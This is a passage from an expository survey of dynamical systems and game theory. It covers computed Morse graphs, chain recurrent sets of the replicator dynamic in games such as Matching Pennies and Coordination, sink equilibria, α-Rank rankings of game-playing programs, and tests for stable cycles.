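| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 4, 5 | 0.292 |
| 4 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 5 | 0 |

Only cells 1 and 5 can return to themselves, so the Morse graph has two nodes and an arrow from cell 1 to cell 5. This matches the map, whose only chain recurrent states are the fixed points 0 and 0.6. The function is 0 on the attractor and 1 on its dual repeller. At any other cell, it is half the sum of the largest distance ratio on any path from that cell and the largest function value among the cells its arrows lead to. This calculation uses both Conley's supremum and the weighted average over the future, in a form that a computer can evaluate.

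Kalies, Mischaikow and VanderVorst proved that as the cells shrink to zero, the recurrent cells, attractors and Lyapunov functions all converge to their counterparts for the map. This result depends on the distances. Functions made by numbering the cells in any order that decreases along the arrows generally don't converge to a Lyapunov function of the map, as Goullet, Harker and colleagues point out in *Efficient Computation of Lyapunov Functions for Morse Decompositions*. They add that any one grid yields only finitely many attractors, so the computed function may be constant along some trajectories on which Conley's function decreases.

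The method identifies every cell that contains a chain recurrent state, because any such cell has a path of arrows leading back to itself. But a cell with such a path may contain no chain recurrent state. The main practical limit is dimension, since a grid with 128 cells along each side has 16,384 cells in two dimensions and about 268 million in four.

### A genetic switch with 16,384 cells

In *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025), Rivas, Kalies and colleagues computed the Morse graph of a genetic switch, in which two genes each make a protein that represses the other gene. Each protein decays at a rate equal to its concentration. Its gene produces it at rate 5 if the other protein's concentration is below 3 and at rate 1 otherwise. The system has two stable states, (5, 1) and (1, 5), with a different gene dominant in each.

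Using the true equations and a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the researchers found nine Morse sets. They relied on knowing what to expect when they grouped these into the two stable states and a region on the boundary between the basins. They then estimated the equations from 50 trajectories and again found nine sets, with basins that overlapped the true ones by 98% and 99.6%. A statistical method that assumes smooth dynamics gave 19 sets and overlaps of 39% and 55%, because the production rates change abruptly. The researchers computed both sets of arrows by following the corners of each cell, which works if the grid is fine enough but is not by itself a proof.

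### What a fixed error hides

The equation x′ = x − x³, with its end states at −1 and 1, shows what changes when ε is fixed instead of arbitrarily small. In this example, each piece of a chain lasts at least one unit of time. With jumps of up to 0.1, the fixed point at 1 becomes a band that reaches down to about 0.88, and every state within about 0.06 of 0 is also recurrent. There are still three components. Once jumps can exceed about 0.365, a chain can go from either end state to the other. The end states and everything between them then belong to a single component, so a function that is constant on components no longer falls anywhere in that interval.

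Rivas and colleagues found the same effect in a system with an unstable fixed point inside an attracting loop. With the true equations they found four Morse sets, which they grouped into the point and the loop. When they used a single cautious bound on how fast nearby states can separate, they found only one set, because the bound added arrows that merged the point with the loop.

Smaller cells and tighter bounds restore the distinction when the error comes from the grid, but no computation can restore it when the error comes from the process itself. In a learning algorithm with a fixed step size, the noise stays at about the same strength, so the algorithm can keep crossing between end states that the exact flow keeps separate.

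## Chain recurrent sets as the outcome of a game, 2016 to 2018

Benaïm and Hirsch had used chains to describe where a noisy learning algorithm can end up. In 2016 Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed defining the outcome of a game as its chain recurrent set. This set depends on how the players learn as well as on the payoffs, and in some games it includes every state the players could be in.

### A game together with a learning rule

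A solution concept assigns to each game the states that count as its outcome. The standard one is Nash equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras start from a game G and a learning rule f, which together produce a flow on the mixed profiles. They define the outcome as the chain recurrent set of that flow, written R(G, f). They work mostly with the replicator dynamic.

Their main reason is that players who learn often do not reach a Nash equilibrium. People commonly defend Nash equilibrium by saying that players will eventually reach it, and when learning rules failed to do so, many researchers concluded that the rules were irrelevant. Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), draw the opposite conclusion. They compare a game to an experiment, whose outcome is whatever happens when one runs it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) still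 describes convergence results as mostly limited to classes with special structure, such as potential games.

They also object that a game can have many Nash equilibria, with no agreed way to choose among them, and that finding even one can take a computer too long. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof used a fixed-point theorem, which shows that an equilibrium exists without describing a process that leads to it. Conley's theorem, which came later, provides an outcome that always exists and a function that decreases as the system approaches it.

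In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes in one direction as the players move toward equilibrium. Conley's function does the same in every game if chain recurrent states replace equilibria, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that "all games are potential games". This is true only in a weak sense, because Conley's function doesn't measure what each player gains by switching strategy, as a potential does. Anyone can calculate a potential from the payoffs, but constructing Conley's function requires the whole future of each trajectory. Conley's function is also constant in Matching Pennies.

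### Matching Pennies in numbers

Let x be the probability that the player who wants to match plays heads, and y the same for the player who wants to differ. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the replicator dynamic is

x′ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)  and  y′ = 2y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Suppose play starts at (0.8, 0.5). The first player earns the same from heads and tails, so x does not change at first. The first player mostly plays heads, so the second does better with tails, and y falls at a rate of 0.3. Once y is below ½, tails is also better for the first player, and x falls too. Play reaches (0.5, 0.2), then (0.2, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.8), and returns to (0.8, 0.5) after about 7 units of time. If the two players exchanged payoffs, they would pass through the same states in the opposite order.

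The players stay on this loop because their total distance from equilibrium never changes, if one measures it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an equilibrium strategy q and a current strategy x, this is

D(q‖x) = Σ qₛ ln(qₛ/xₛ)

where the sum runs over the player's pure strategies. It is zero when x equals q, and it grows without limit as the probability of any strategy that q uses approaches zero. When q is a fair coin, it equals −½ ln(4x(1 − x)), which is about 0.223 at x = 0.8 and 0 at x = 0.5. The total at (0.8, 0.5) is therefore 0.223, and it is the same at the other three states. Between the first two, play passes through about (0.724, 0.276), where each player contributes half of the total.

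### Why every state recurs

Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has a fully mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies, then its whole state space is a single chain component under the replicator dynamic.

First, the total divergence is constant. The replicator equation gives the rate of change of ln xₛ as uₛ − ū, so a player's divergence falls at the rate Σ qₛuₛ − ū, which is what the player would gain by switching to the equilibrium strategy at that moment. Let v be the first player's equilibrium payoff and p the current payoff. The second player's equilibrium strategy uses every option, so all of those options must give the second player the same payoff against the first player's equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, the first player's equilibrium strategy therefore yields v whatever the opponent does, and switching to it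 would gain v − p. The second player would likewise gain p − v. These gains sum to zero, so one player's divergence rises as fast as the other's falls.

The next step is to change variables, because the flow need not preserve volume when states are described by their probabilities. One strategy of each player serves as a reference, with probability x₀, and zₛ = ln(xₛ/x₀) describes each other strategy s. Then zₛ changes at the rate uₛ − u₀, which depends only on the opponent's strategy. In these variables the flow preserves volume, for the same reason that the frictionless pendulum preserves area.

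The third step applies Poincaré's recurrence theorem. The new variables run to infinity as probabilities approach zero, so the total volume is infinite and states could drift away forever if the total divergence were not constant. The states whose total divergence is at most some number n form a closed, bounded region that the flow maps onto itself, so almost every state in it returns arbitrarily close to where it started. The regions for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on together cover all states in which every strategy has positive probability.

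Finally, states that return in this way are chain recurrent, and the chain recurrent set is closed, so it also contains the few remaining states and the boundary. Since the state space is connected, the whole space is a single chain component. The conclusion about chains was new, but the first step was already known, and Piliouras had proved a form of the recurrence result with Jeff Shamma in 2014.

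Every orbit in Matching Pennies closes, but orbits in larger games may only return near their starting points. Papadimitriou and Piliouras simulate Rock–Paper–Scissors from three starts. In one, both players begin with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.38, a total divergence of about 0.006, and stay close to the equilibrium. The argument also covers networks in which each player plays a zero-sum game with each neighbour. Victor Boone and Piliouras studied recurrence in such games in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019).

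### A dominated strategy in the outcome

If no equilibrium is fully mixed, the total divergence from a suitable equilibrium falls along every trajectory on which all strategies have positive probability. Papadimitriou and Piliouras note that only strategies used in some equilibrium then survive in the long run, but they take this case no further. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the chain recurrent set is in general larger than the set of states that use only the surviving strategies. States very near that smaller set may move far away before they return, so the convergence is not uniform.

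A variant of Matching Pennies shows how much larger it can be. The second player has a third option, wasteful tails, which counts as tails but gives the first player an extra half point. Ordinary tails is always better for the second player by half a point, so the ratio of the probability of wasteful tails to that of ordinary tails shrinks by about 39% per unit of time, and play approaches ordinary Matching Pennies. The game even has a continuous Lyapunov function, −x(1 − x)hk, where h and k are the second player's probabilities of heads and ordinary tails. It falls strictly whenever every option has positive probability, because x(1 − x)hk grows at a relative rate equal to the probability of wasteful tails.

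Yet every state is chain recurrent. Biggar and Shames proved that this happens whenever players can get from any pure profile to any other by a series of switches that each benefit the player who makes them, as they can here. A chain first follows the flow until wasteful tails has almost disappeared, then jumps to a state without it. Small jumps then move play outwards from orbit to orbit of Matching Pennies, until ordinary tails is so rare that one more jump removes it. Wasteful tails is now the second player's only alternative to heads, so it can grow to any share. A last jump brings back a trace of ordinary tails, and the flow returns to the start. The states without wasteful tails play the same role in this chain as the edges did in Conley's square.

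The outcome of this game therefore includes states in which the second player almost always gives up half a point and gains nothing in return. No exact trajectory in which all options are in use stays near these states, and returning to them requires a well-chosen series of errors.

### Potential games and Sard's theorem

Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that in potential games the chain recurrent states are exactly the fixed points of the replicator dynamic. These are the profiles in which every strategy a player uses earns that player the same payoff. They include every Nash equilibrium and every pure profile.

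The potential Φ rises at the rate

dΦ/dt = Σ xₛ(uₛ − ū)²

where the sum runs over all strategies of all players, and ū is the average of the player to whom s belongs. Each player thus contributes the variance of their strategies' payoffs. In Coordination, where the potential is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), a start at (0.8, 0.5) gives the first player equal payoffs from heads and tails, and the second player 0.6 from heads and −0.6 from tails. The potential rises at the rate 0 + 0.36. The rate is zero only when every variance is zero, and then the state is a fixed point.

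This is not enough, because chains could still climb along fixed points, as they do on the edges of Conley's square. A potential game can also have whole lines of fixed points, for instance when a player has two strategies with identical payoffs and shifting probability from one to the other changes nothing. The proof must show that the potential does not take an entire interval of values on such lines.

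Sard's theorem shows that the values of Φ at the fixed points contain no interval. The fixed points fall into finitely many groups, according to which strategies the players use. Within a group, each player's probabilities add up to 1, so one of them is redundant and Φ is a polynomial in the rest. At a fixed point, shifting probability between two strategies that a player uses leaves Φ unchanged to first order, because both earn the same payoff. The polynomial's partial derivatives are therefore all zero there, so by Sard's theorem its values at the group's fixed points have total length zero. Because there are finitely many groups, the values at all the fixed points together also have total length zero, which rules out an interval.

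So only the fixed points are chain recurrent, as with gradient descent. The same proof covers weighted potential games, in which a player's gain from changing strategy equals the change in the potential times a positive constant for that player.

### Five components in Coordination

In Coordination the chain recurrent set consists of five points, the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium at (½, ½), and each point is a separate component. Chains lead from the two mismatched profiles to the mixed equilibrium, and from there to the two matching profiles, but no chain with small enough jumps leads back. Trajectories with x + y greater than 1 end with both players on heads, and those with x + y less than 1 end with both on tails. Play starting at (0.8, 0.5) therefore settles on heads, whereas in Matching Pennies it circles forever.

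The potential is 1 at both matching profiles, 0 at the mixed equilibrium and −1 at both mismatched profiles. A complete Lyapunov function must take a lower value at one matching profile than at the other, as it must for the two end states of x′ = x − x³, though the payoffs give no reason to prefer either profile.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras think that analyzing a game should mean finding the components and their order, rather than its Nash equilibria. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, they narrow the outcome to components that no chain leaves, because small random jumps eventually carry play out of all the others. This leaves the two matching profiles in Coordination and the whole square in Matching Pennies. They could not prove that every game has such a component, and suggested a finite substitute, the Markov–Conley chain, which can be computed from the preference graph.

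### One equilibrium, opposed incentives

Coordination and Matching Pennies have the same five fixed points, including the mixed equilibrium, although the players' interests coincide in one game and conflict in the other. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show that if a game with N players and m strategies per player, where m is at least 3, has a fully mixed equilibrium, then except in degenerate cases at least 2 to the power Nm different games share that equilibrium. For a game the size of Rock–Paper–Scissors, that is at least 64 games. Two games count as different if neither can be turned into the other by multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or by adding amounts that do not depend on that player's own choice.

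The proof first subtracts from every payoff what the player's equilibrium strategy would earn against the same choices by the others. This changes no one's incentives, and each pure strategy now earns zero on average against the others' equilibrium strategies. Any set of strategies can then be flipped, meaning that all their payoffs are multiplied by −1. The averages are still zero, so no player can gain by deviating and the equilibrium is preserved. Each of the Nm strategies can be flipped or left alone, which gives the number of games. Flipping all of one player's strategies in Rock-Paper-Scissors turns it into a game in which both players always receive the same payoff.

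Many of the other flips produce games that nobody would think to study, so the number matters less than the method. The equilibrium condition concerns payoffs at a single point and does not determine how they change nearby. In a potential game, these changes make a mixed equilibrium unstable, because, as Piliouras and colleagues show, it is a saddle of the potential except in degenerate cases. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so its second derivative along any one of them is zero. The curvatures of the potential in its principal directions therefore add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, some are positive and others negative. In Coordination, the potential rises from (½, ½) along one diagonal of the square and falls along the other.

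The chain recurrent set distinguishes Coordination, which has five chain recurrent points, from Matching Pennies, where the whole square is chain recurrent. But it does not distinguish every pair of games with opposed incentives, because multiplying everyone's payoffs by −1 reverses the replicator flow, which leaves the chain recurrent set unchanged. Two players who want to match therefore have the same five components as two who want to differ, but in reverse order, so we need the order as well as the set to tell what the players want.

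### An outcome that leaves nothing out

If the outcome of a game is the whole state space, it seems to predict nothing. Biggar and Shames come close to this objection in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022). They ask that a solution concept exist in every game, be efficiently computable, and have almost all states converge to it and stay there. They concede in a footnote that the entire strategy space meets all three criteria, but call it "not a particularly enlightening solution".

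Papadimitriou and Piliouras find that the chain recurrent set tends to be large when players' incentives conflict, and that arbitrarily small errors can then take play from any state to any other. The set tends to be small when incentives agree, so they conclude that learning is easier in collaborative settings.

This reply establishes what errors could do, but it is weaker evidence of what players will do. Without errors, play in Matching Pennies is entirely predictable, because the starting state determines the loop and the time it takes to go round. Getting from a pure profile to the equilibrium by jumps of at most 0.01 takes about 50 jumps, nearly all of them inwards. An actual algorithm's errors can push play the other way. Papadimitriou and Piliouras cite work by James Bailey and Piliouras showing that multiplicative weights moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary.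 With a learning rate of 0.1, the first round from (0.8, 0.5) raises the total divergence from 0.2231 to 0.2248, and later rounds keep raising it. The chain recurrent set contains the whole spiral but does not show that play moves outwards.

An alternative is to report the average of play over time. In Matching Pennies, ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 2(2y − 1) and returns to its starting value after each cycle, so y averages ½ over a cycle, and x does too by the same argument. The players are therefore at the Nash equilibrium on average, although if they start at (0.8, 0.5) they never get closer to it than 0.3. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) reports averages of this kind for zero-sum games whose payoffs also evolve. Play in these games never settles either, but the average strategies and payoffs converge to those of the equilibrium.

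Papadimitriou and Piliouras reject this use of the word "converge", saying one could as well call the moon's orbit a weak form of convergence to the earth. Their objection matters when we care about more than the average strategy. Piliouras and colleagues consider a large population of drivers choosing between two identical roads. Each driver's cost is the share of drivers on the same road raised to the power p. At equilibrium, half of them take each road. If the drivers learn by multiplicative weights with large enough steps, most of them switch back and forth together. The share on each road still averages one half over time, but as the steps grow, the average cost approaches 2ᵖ times the lowest possible, or eight times for p = 3. With small steps, which make the drivers react less strongly, they settle at the equilibrium. The paper also gives an example with six players who have two strategies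 each. From symmetric starts, their play is chaotic, but their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Averaging the quantity of interest can be more informative than averaging the strategies. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiplicative weights in a two-road game like this one. It uses natural invariant measures, which are probability distributions that describe how much time play spends in each part of the state space, for typical starting states in some region. Such a measure gives the long-run average of any continuous quantity, including costs and payoffs, even when play is chaotic. It describes the drivers far better than "the whole interval" or "half on each road" does. But it requires different starting states to lead to the same averages, and Matching Pennies has no such measure under the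 replicator dynamic, because each loop stays at its own distance from the equilibrium.

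## Finding the stable outcomes from the payoffs, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Papadimitriou and Piliouras narrowed the outcome of a game to its sink chain components, which play cannot leave through small random jumps. Such a component can have a complicated shape, and play inside it can be chaotic, so they looked for a finite substitute that a computer can find from the payoffs.

### A random walk on the pure profiles

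The preference graph has one node for each pure profile. An arrow joins two profiles if they differ only in one player's strategy, and it points to the profile that player prefers. If only that player mixes, and only between those two strategies, the replicator dynamic moves play along the arrow. A path of arrows therefore gives a chain, in which play follows the first arrow almost to its end, jumps onto the second, and so on.

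A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced the idea in 2005 to measure how much selfish play harms the players as a group. A sink equilibrium with a single profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium, because a walk along the arrows of a finite graph must eventually enter a set it cannot leave.

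A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Papadimitriou and Piliouras turned each sink equilibrium into a Markov chain by assigning a probability to every arrow out of a profile. In the simplest version, all the arrows out of a profile are equally likely. They called the result a Markov–Conley chain. Coordination has two of these chains, and each stays at one matching profile forever. Matching Pennies has one, which cycles through all four profiles.

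Lloyd Shapley's game of 1964 is a larger example. With payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and the row player's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

At Top–Left, only the column player can gain, by moving to Right. The row player then gains by moving to Bottom, the column player by moving to Centre, the row player by moving to Middle, the column player by moving to Left, and the row player by moving back to Top. Each of these six profiles has exactly one outgoing arrow, so the walk repeats this cycle forever and visits each profile a sixth of the time. In the other three profiles both players earn 0, and every switch leads into the cycle, which is therefore the only sink equilibrium. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random among all three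 strategies and earn 1 on average. On the cycle, each player earns 1 half the time and 2 the other half.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved that a noisy version of multiplicative weights reaches a sink equilibrium with probability one. Each round adds a small random error to every nonzero probability. At a pure profile, a randomly chosen player also shifts a little probability to another strategy, since otherwise play could stop at any pure profile. The errors follow a normal distribution, so the proof can use large but very rare errors. Papadimitriou and Piliouras wanted a version with bounded errors, which would be more realistic.

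The 2018 graph has no arrow between two profiles that give the deviating player the same payoff, but later papers draw arrows in both directions. The replicator dynamic does not move a player between two strategies with equal payoffs, so every mixture of them is a fixed point, and a chain can cross the mixtures by small jumps, as it crosses the edges of Conley's square. Without these arrows, a profile could count as an outcome even though chains lead out of it.

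### Ranking programs with α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of walk to rank game-playing programs. The Elo rating gives each program one number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. α-Rank starts from a table of results, such as how often each program beats each of the others, and treats choosing a program as a strategy in a larger game.

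For each player in the larger game, the method imagines a population of m individuals who all use the same program. Occasionally one individual, the mutant, changes to another program. Individuals then copy one another, and are more likely to copy those who do better, until the new program has either taken over the population or died out. Mutations are so rare that this process ends before the next one occurs. If the new program's payoff is higher by d, it takes over with probability

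ρ(d) = (1 − exp(−αd)) / (1 − exp(−mαd))

or 1/m if d is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a mutant with an advantage of one point takes over with a probability of 9.6%, one with equal payoff with a probability of 2%, and one with a disadvantage of one point with a probability of 0.07%.

Each state of the Markov chain is a pure profile, which assigns one program to each population. At each step, one of the possible single changes is selected at random and made with probability ρ(d). Every change has some chance of success, so the chain can get from any profile to any other. The share of time it spends in each profile therefore settles to a fixed value, which is the profile's score. If the larger game is symmetric, a single population is enough, and each program gets a score.

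As α grows, ρ(d) approaches 1 for every improvement and 0 for every loss, so the chain increasingly follows the arrows of the preference graph. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. At that point, within a sink equilibrium, only the direction of each preference matters. They illustrate this with a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. Its Nash equilibrium uses the three strategies with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each of them a third. Likewise, α-Rank treats a program that wins 51% of its matches against another the same as one that wins 99%.

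Of seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo, the one that combined all three of its main components received the entire score. Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked 56 snapshots from a single training run of the chess program AlphaZero. The last snapshot scored 0.39, and one taken 93.9% of the way through training came second with 0.22. A snapshot from 86.4% of the way through came fifth, above three that had trained for longer. Among ten agents that played simulated football in teams of two, six kept a positive score, and the results contained many cycles. The top three were the same agents that the original football study had singled out. These rankings agree with what people already believed about the strongest programs, but no independent standard was available to check the finer distinctions.

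If a game has several sink equilibria, their α-Rank scores depend on rare moves against the arrows, and so depend heavily on the sizes of the payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places. They get 3 and 2 if they meet at the opera, 2 and 3 if they meet at the movies, and nothing if they miss each other. α-Rank gives each meeting place half the score. Multiplying the first person's payoffs by ten doesn't change the sink equilibria or anyone's preferences, even between gambles. But the smallest loss a person can take by leaving the opera is still 2, while the smallest loss from leaving the movies rises from 2 to 3. At large α, the movies therefore get almost all of the score.

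Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method tractable because its running time grows no faster than the cube of the number of profiles. But if ten players have ten programs each, there are ten billion profiles.

### Where play ends up from a given start

Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, cite later work that used these tools to rank and train agents. They themselves ask how likely play is to end in each sink when a game has several. They propose to understand a game as a map from a probability distribution over starting states to a distribution over sink equilibria. Their walk on the preference graph takes each arrow with probability proportional to the deviating player's gain.

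Suppose that two players each get 2 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. From a mismatched profile, one player can gain 2 by switching and the other can gain 1, so the walk ends on heads with probability ⅔. If the walk is equally likely to start at each of the four pure profiles, it ends on heads with probability ¼ + ½ × ⅔ = 7/12.

The replicator dynamic gives a different answer if the starting state is equally likely to be anywhere in the square of mixed profiles. The basin of heads covers about 74% of the square, and the boundary between the two basins is the curve x² + xy + y² − 2(x + y) + 1 = 0, where x and y are the two probabilities of heads. α-Rank gives a third answer, with scores in a potential game proportional to exp((m − 1)αΦ), where Φ is the potential (here, the shared payoff).

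| Method | Both on heads | Both on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from a random pure profile | 58% | 42% |
| Replicator dynamic from a random mixed profile | 74% | 26% |
| α-Rank with m = 50 and α = 0.1 | 99% | 1% |

The first two rows differ because they use different starting distributions. α-Rank ignores the starting distribution and measures how much time populations would spend at each profile if rare mutations continued forever, so its score of 99% is a poor guide to what two players who learn the game once would do.

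For a walk without ties, the probabilities of ending in a given sink solve a system of linear equations. The probability from profile i is the average of the probabilities from the profiles the walk may visit next, weighted by how likely each step is. Ties make the problem harder. Crossing a tie takes a random walk of about 1/σ² tiny steps of size σ, so Hakim and colleagues give every tie arrow a probability ε and let ε shrink to zero.

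Some groups of profiles then have only tie arrows leading out. The walk stays in such a group so long that where it entered no longer affects where it leaves, so every profile in the group has the same chances of ending in each sink. The algorithm replaces the group with a single node that has ordinary arrows. The probability of each new arrow is proportional to the tie's weight times the share of time the walk spends at the profile where the tie begins. Repeating this step removes all the ties that matter, and the linear equations give the remaining probabilities. The whole calculation takes time almost proportional to the number of arrows with the fastest known methods for each part. In one of the paper's examples, a pure Nash equilibrium with a tie arrow leading out of it belongs to no sink, so the walk eventually leaves it.

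No such algorithm exists for mixed starting states. Hakim and colleagues instead sampled these states at random, simulated a noisy replicator dynamic many times from each one, and counted where the runs ended. They did this on a laptop for random games of various sizes, until the estimated distribution was within 1% of its value at the end of the experiment. An estimate that meets this criterion has mostly stopped changing but could still be wrong.

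### Do sink equilibria match attractors?

All these methods use sink equilibria as stand-ins for the outcomes of the replicator dynamic. In *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, Biggar and Shames note that α-Rank is a valid ranking only if these stand-ins are good. They add that a theorem in the 2018 paper connecting sink chain components with sink equilibria was stated without proof and is not true in general. They prove that, for the replicator dynamic, every sink chain component and every attractor contains a sink equilibrium.

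The proof for attractors uses the fact that in every game, in suitable variables, the replicator dynamic preserves volume wherever every strategy has positive probability. An attractor cannot lie entirely in that region, because the set of states around it would have to shrink in volume. It must therefore contain states in which some strategy has probability zero. The same argument applies to the smaller game without that strategy, and repeating it shows that the attractor contains a pure profile. The attractor also contains every profile that can be reached from there by following arrows, so it contains a whole sink equilibrium.

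An attractor is minimal if it contains no smaller attractor. Minimal attractors do not overlap, so a game has at most as many of them as it has sink equilibria, and that number is finite. Biggar and Shames conjectured that the two numbers are always equal, with exactly one sink equilibrium in each minimal attractor. Under a stronger conjecture, the attractor is also exactly the content of the sink equilibrium, meaning all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to pure profiles in the sink. In Shapley's game the content is the loop made of the six edges between neighbouring profiles. Both conjectures hold for zero-sum and potential games.

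Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved both in 2025. Their counterexamples rely on what they call a local source. A state in the content of a sink equilibrium is a local source if, in some smaller part of the game that extends beyond the content, every switch to an unused strategy benefits the player who makes it. Trajectories can leave such a state through mixed profiles that the preference graph does not represent.

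In the core of their three-player example, each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. Let a be the profile in which all choose 0 and b the one in which all choose 1. Arrows lead from a to the three profiles with a single 1, where everyone gets 1 and nobody wants to switch. Two of the players also have a third strategy, which adds a path from those profiles back to a. As a result, a and b belong to different sink equilibria, and no path of arrows leads from a to b.

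The replicator dynamic does connect them. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the probabilities of choosing 1, then

x₁′ = x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃)

and the equations for x₂ and x₃ have the same form. If all three probabilities have the same value w, they stay equal, and

w′ = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)²

The right-hand side is positive except at 0, ½ and 1, so one trajectory leads from a to the state where everyone tosses a fair coin, and another leads from that state to b.

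Any attractor that contains *a* must contain the first trajectory. Far enough back in time, any state on that trajectory was arbitrarily close to *a*, and states near an attractor converge to it uniformly, so the state must be in the attractor. Attractors are closed, so the attractor also contains the fair-coin state, and the same argument shows that it contains the second trajectory and *b*. Every minimal attractor that contains the first sink equilibrium therefore contains the second, and the game has two sink equilibria but only one minimal attractor.

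Very few trajectories take this route. The quantities xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) all grow at the same relative rate, (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃), so their ratios never change. If the players start near a and the first player is slightly more likely than the others to choose 1, that player's probability passes ½ first. The other two then return to 0, and play ends at a profile in the first sink. Only players who start with equal probabilities reach the fair-coin state. But with a little noise, play that keeps returning to a will occasionally pass close enough to the fair-coin state to end at b. α-Rank can miss such a route because its chain has no states in which players mix, though its scores remain correct for its own model of populations.

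The same construction fails with two players. If every switch away from profile A and every switch into profile B is an improvement for the player who switches, then the first player can switch from A towards B and the second can follow, so two arrows lead from A to B. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead took a larger game and joined several trajectories between mixed equilibria of small parts of it. Together, these trajectories again connect two sinks that no path of arrows connects.

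### A test for sinks that are attractors

Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which the stronger conjecture does hold for two players. A cavity is a part of the game with two strategies for each player, in which exactly three of the four profiles belong to the sink equilibrium. Take the profile opposite the missing one, and add up what the players would gain by switching away from it to each of its two neighbours, counting losses as negative. The sink is pseudoconvex if this sum is not positive in any cavity. (The formal definition requires a negative sum, but the paper applies the condition to Shapley's game, where the sum is zero.)

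In Shapley's game with the payoffs above, every arrow on the cycle is a gain of 1. Each cavity has one arrow of the cycle leading into the relevant profile and one leading out, so switching back loses 1 and switching onward gains 1, and the two cancel. If both switches were gains, the profile would be a local source.

The proof uses the total probability of all pure profiles outside the sink. Near the content of a pseudoconvex sink, this total falls along trajectories, so it is a Lyapunov function there. Unlike Conley's function, it can be computed from the players' current probabilities alone. The condition is also quick to check, because a computer can go through the cavities one by one. If the condition fails, though, the proof doesn't show whether or where trajectories escape.

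### Cycles that players keep following

The condition is not necessary. The attracting loops in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* are also sink equilibria, but they are not pseudoconvex when the gains along them are unequal. One such loop, a cycle of six profiles, is the sink of a three-player game that James Jordan published in 1993. Earlier proofs for that game needed special assumptions about the payoffs.

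The paper also gives a test for the stability of cycles that are not sinks. The test is first derived for best-response dynamics, a learning rule under which each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned and always uses the one with the highest total. Between two switches, everyone's strategy is fixed and the totals grow at constant rates. Multiplying the totals at one switch by a matrix therefore gives the totals at the next, and the product of these matrices around the cycle gives the totals after a full lap. The cycle is stable if this product has a real eigenvalue that is greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if totals in the proportions of its eigenvector make the players visit the profiles in the right order and spend a positive amount of time at each. The same test works for the replicator dynamic, because a cycle is stable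 under that dynamic if and only if it is stable under best-response dynamics.

For Shapley's game with the payoffs above, the eigenvalue is about 273. In the long run, each stay at a profile lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before, so each lap of six stays lasts about 273 times as long as the previous lap. By the end of a stay, the players have spent about 61% of their time so far at that profile. The averages of their strategies therefore never settle, and the equal shares in the Markov–Conley chain reflect how often the players visit each profile, not how long they stay. In Matching Pennies, the eigenvalue is 1, so every lap takes equally long, and the players keep cycling without approaching any particular orbit.

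Most stable cycles are not attractors. They draw in an open set of states in which every strategy has positive probability, but an attractor must draw in all nearby states, including those in which some strategies have probability zero.

The test checks a given cycle in time polynomial in its length, but does not find cycles. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can decide if a game has a stable cycle. The search is difficult partly because a stable sequence may visit the same profile several times in one lap, so there is no known limit on its length in terms of the game's size. The paper conjectures that the players take turns switching in every stable cycle of a two-player game, which would leave fewer sequences to check.

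## Why no learning rule is known to reach Nash equilibria in every game, 2012 to 2026

Papadimitriou and Piliouras gave up Nash equilibrium as the outcome of a game because common learning rules often fail to reach it. A better rule would steadily lower some quantity in every game and stop only at Nash equilibria. No continuous rule can do this in the strictest sense. Some rules do it in a weaker sense, but the known ones probably require too much computation for any player.

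### A game whose equilibria form a loop

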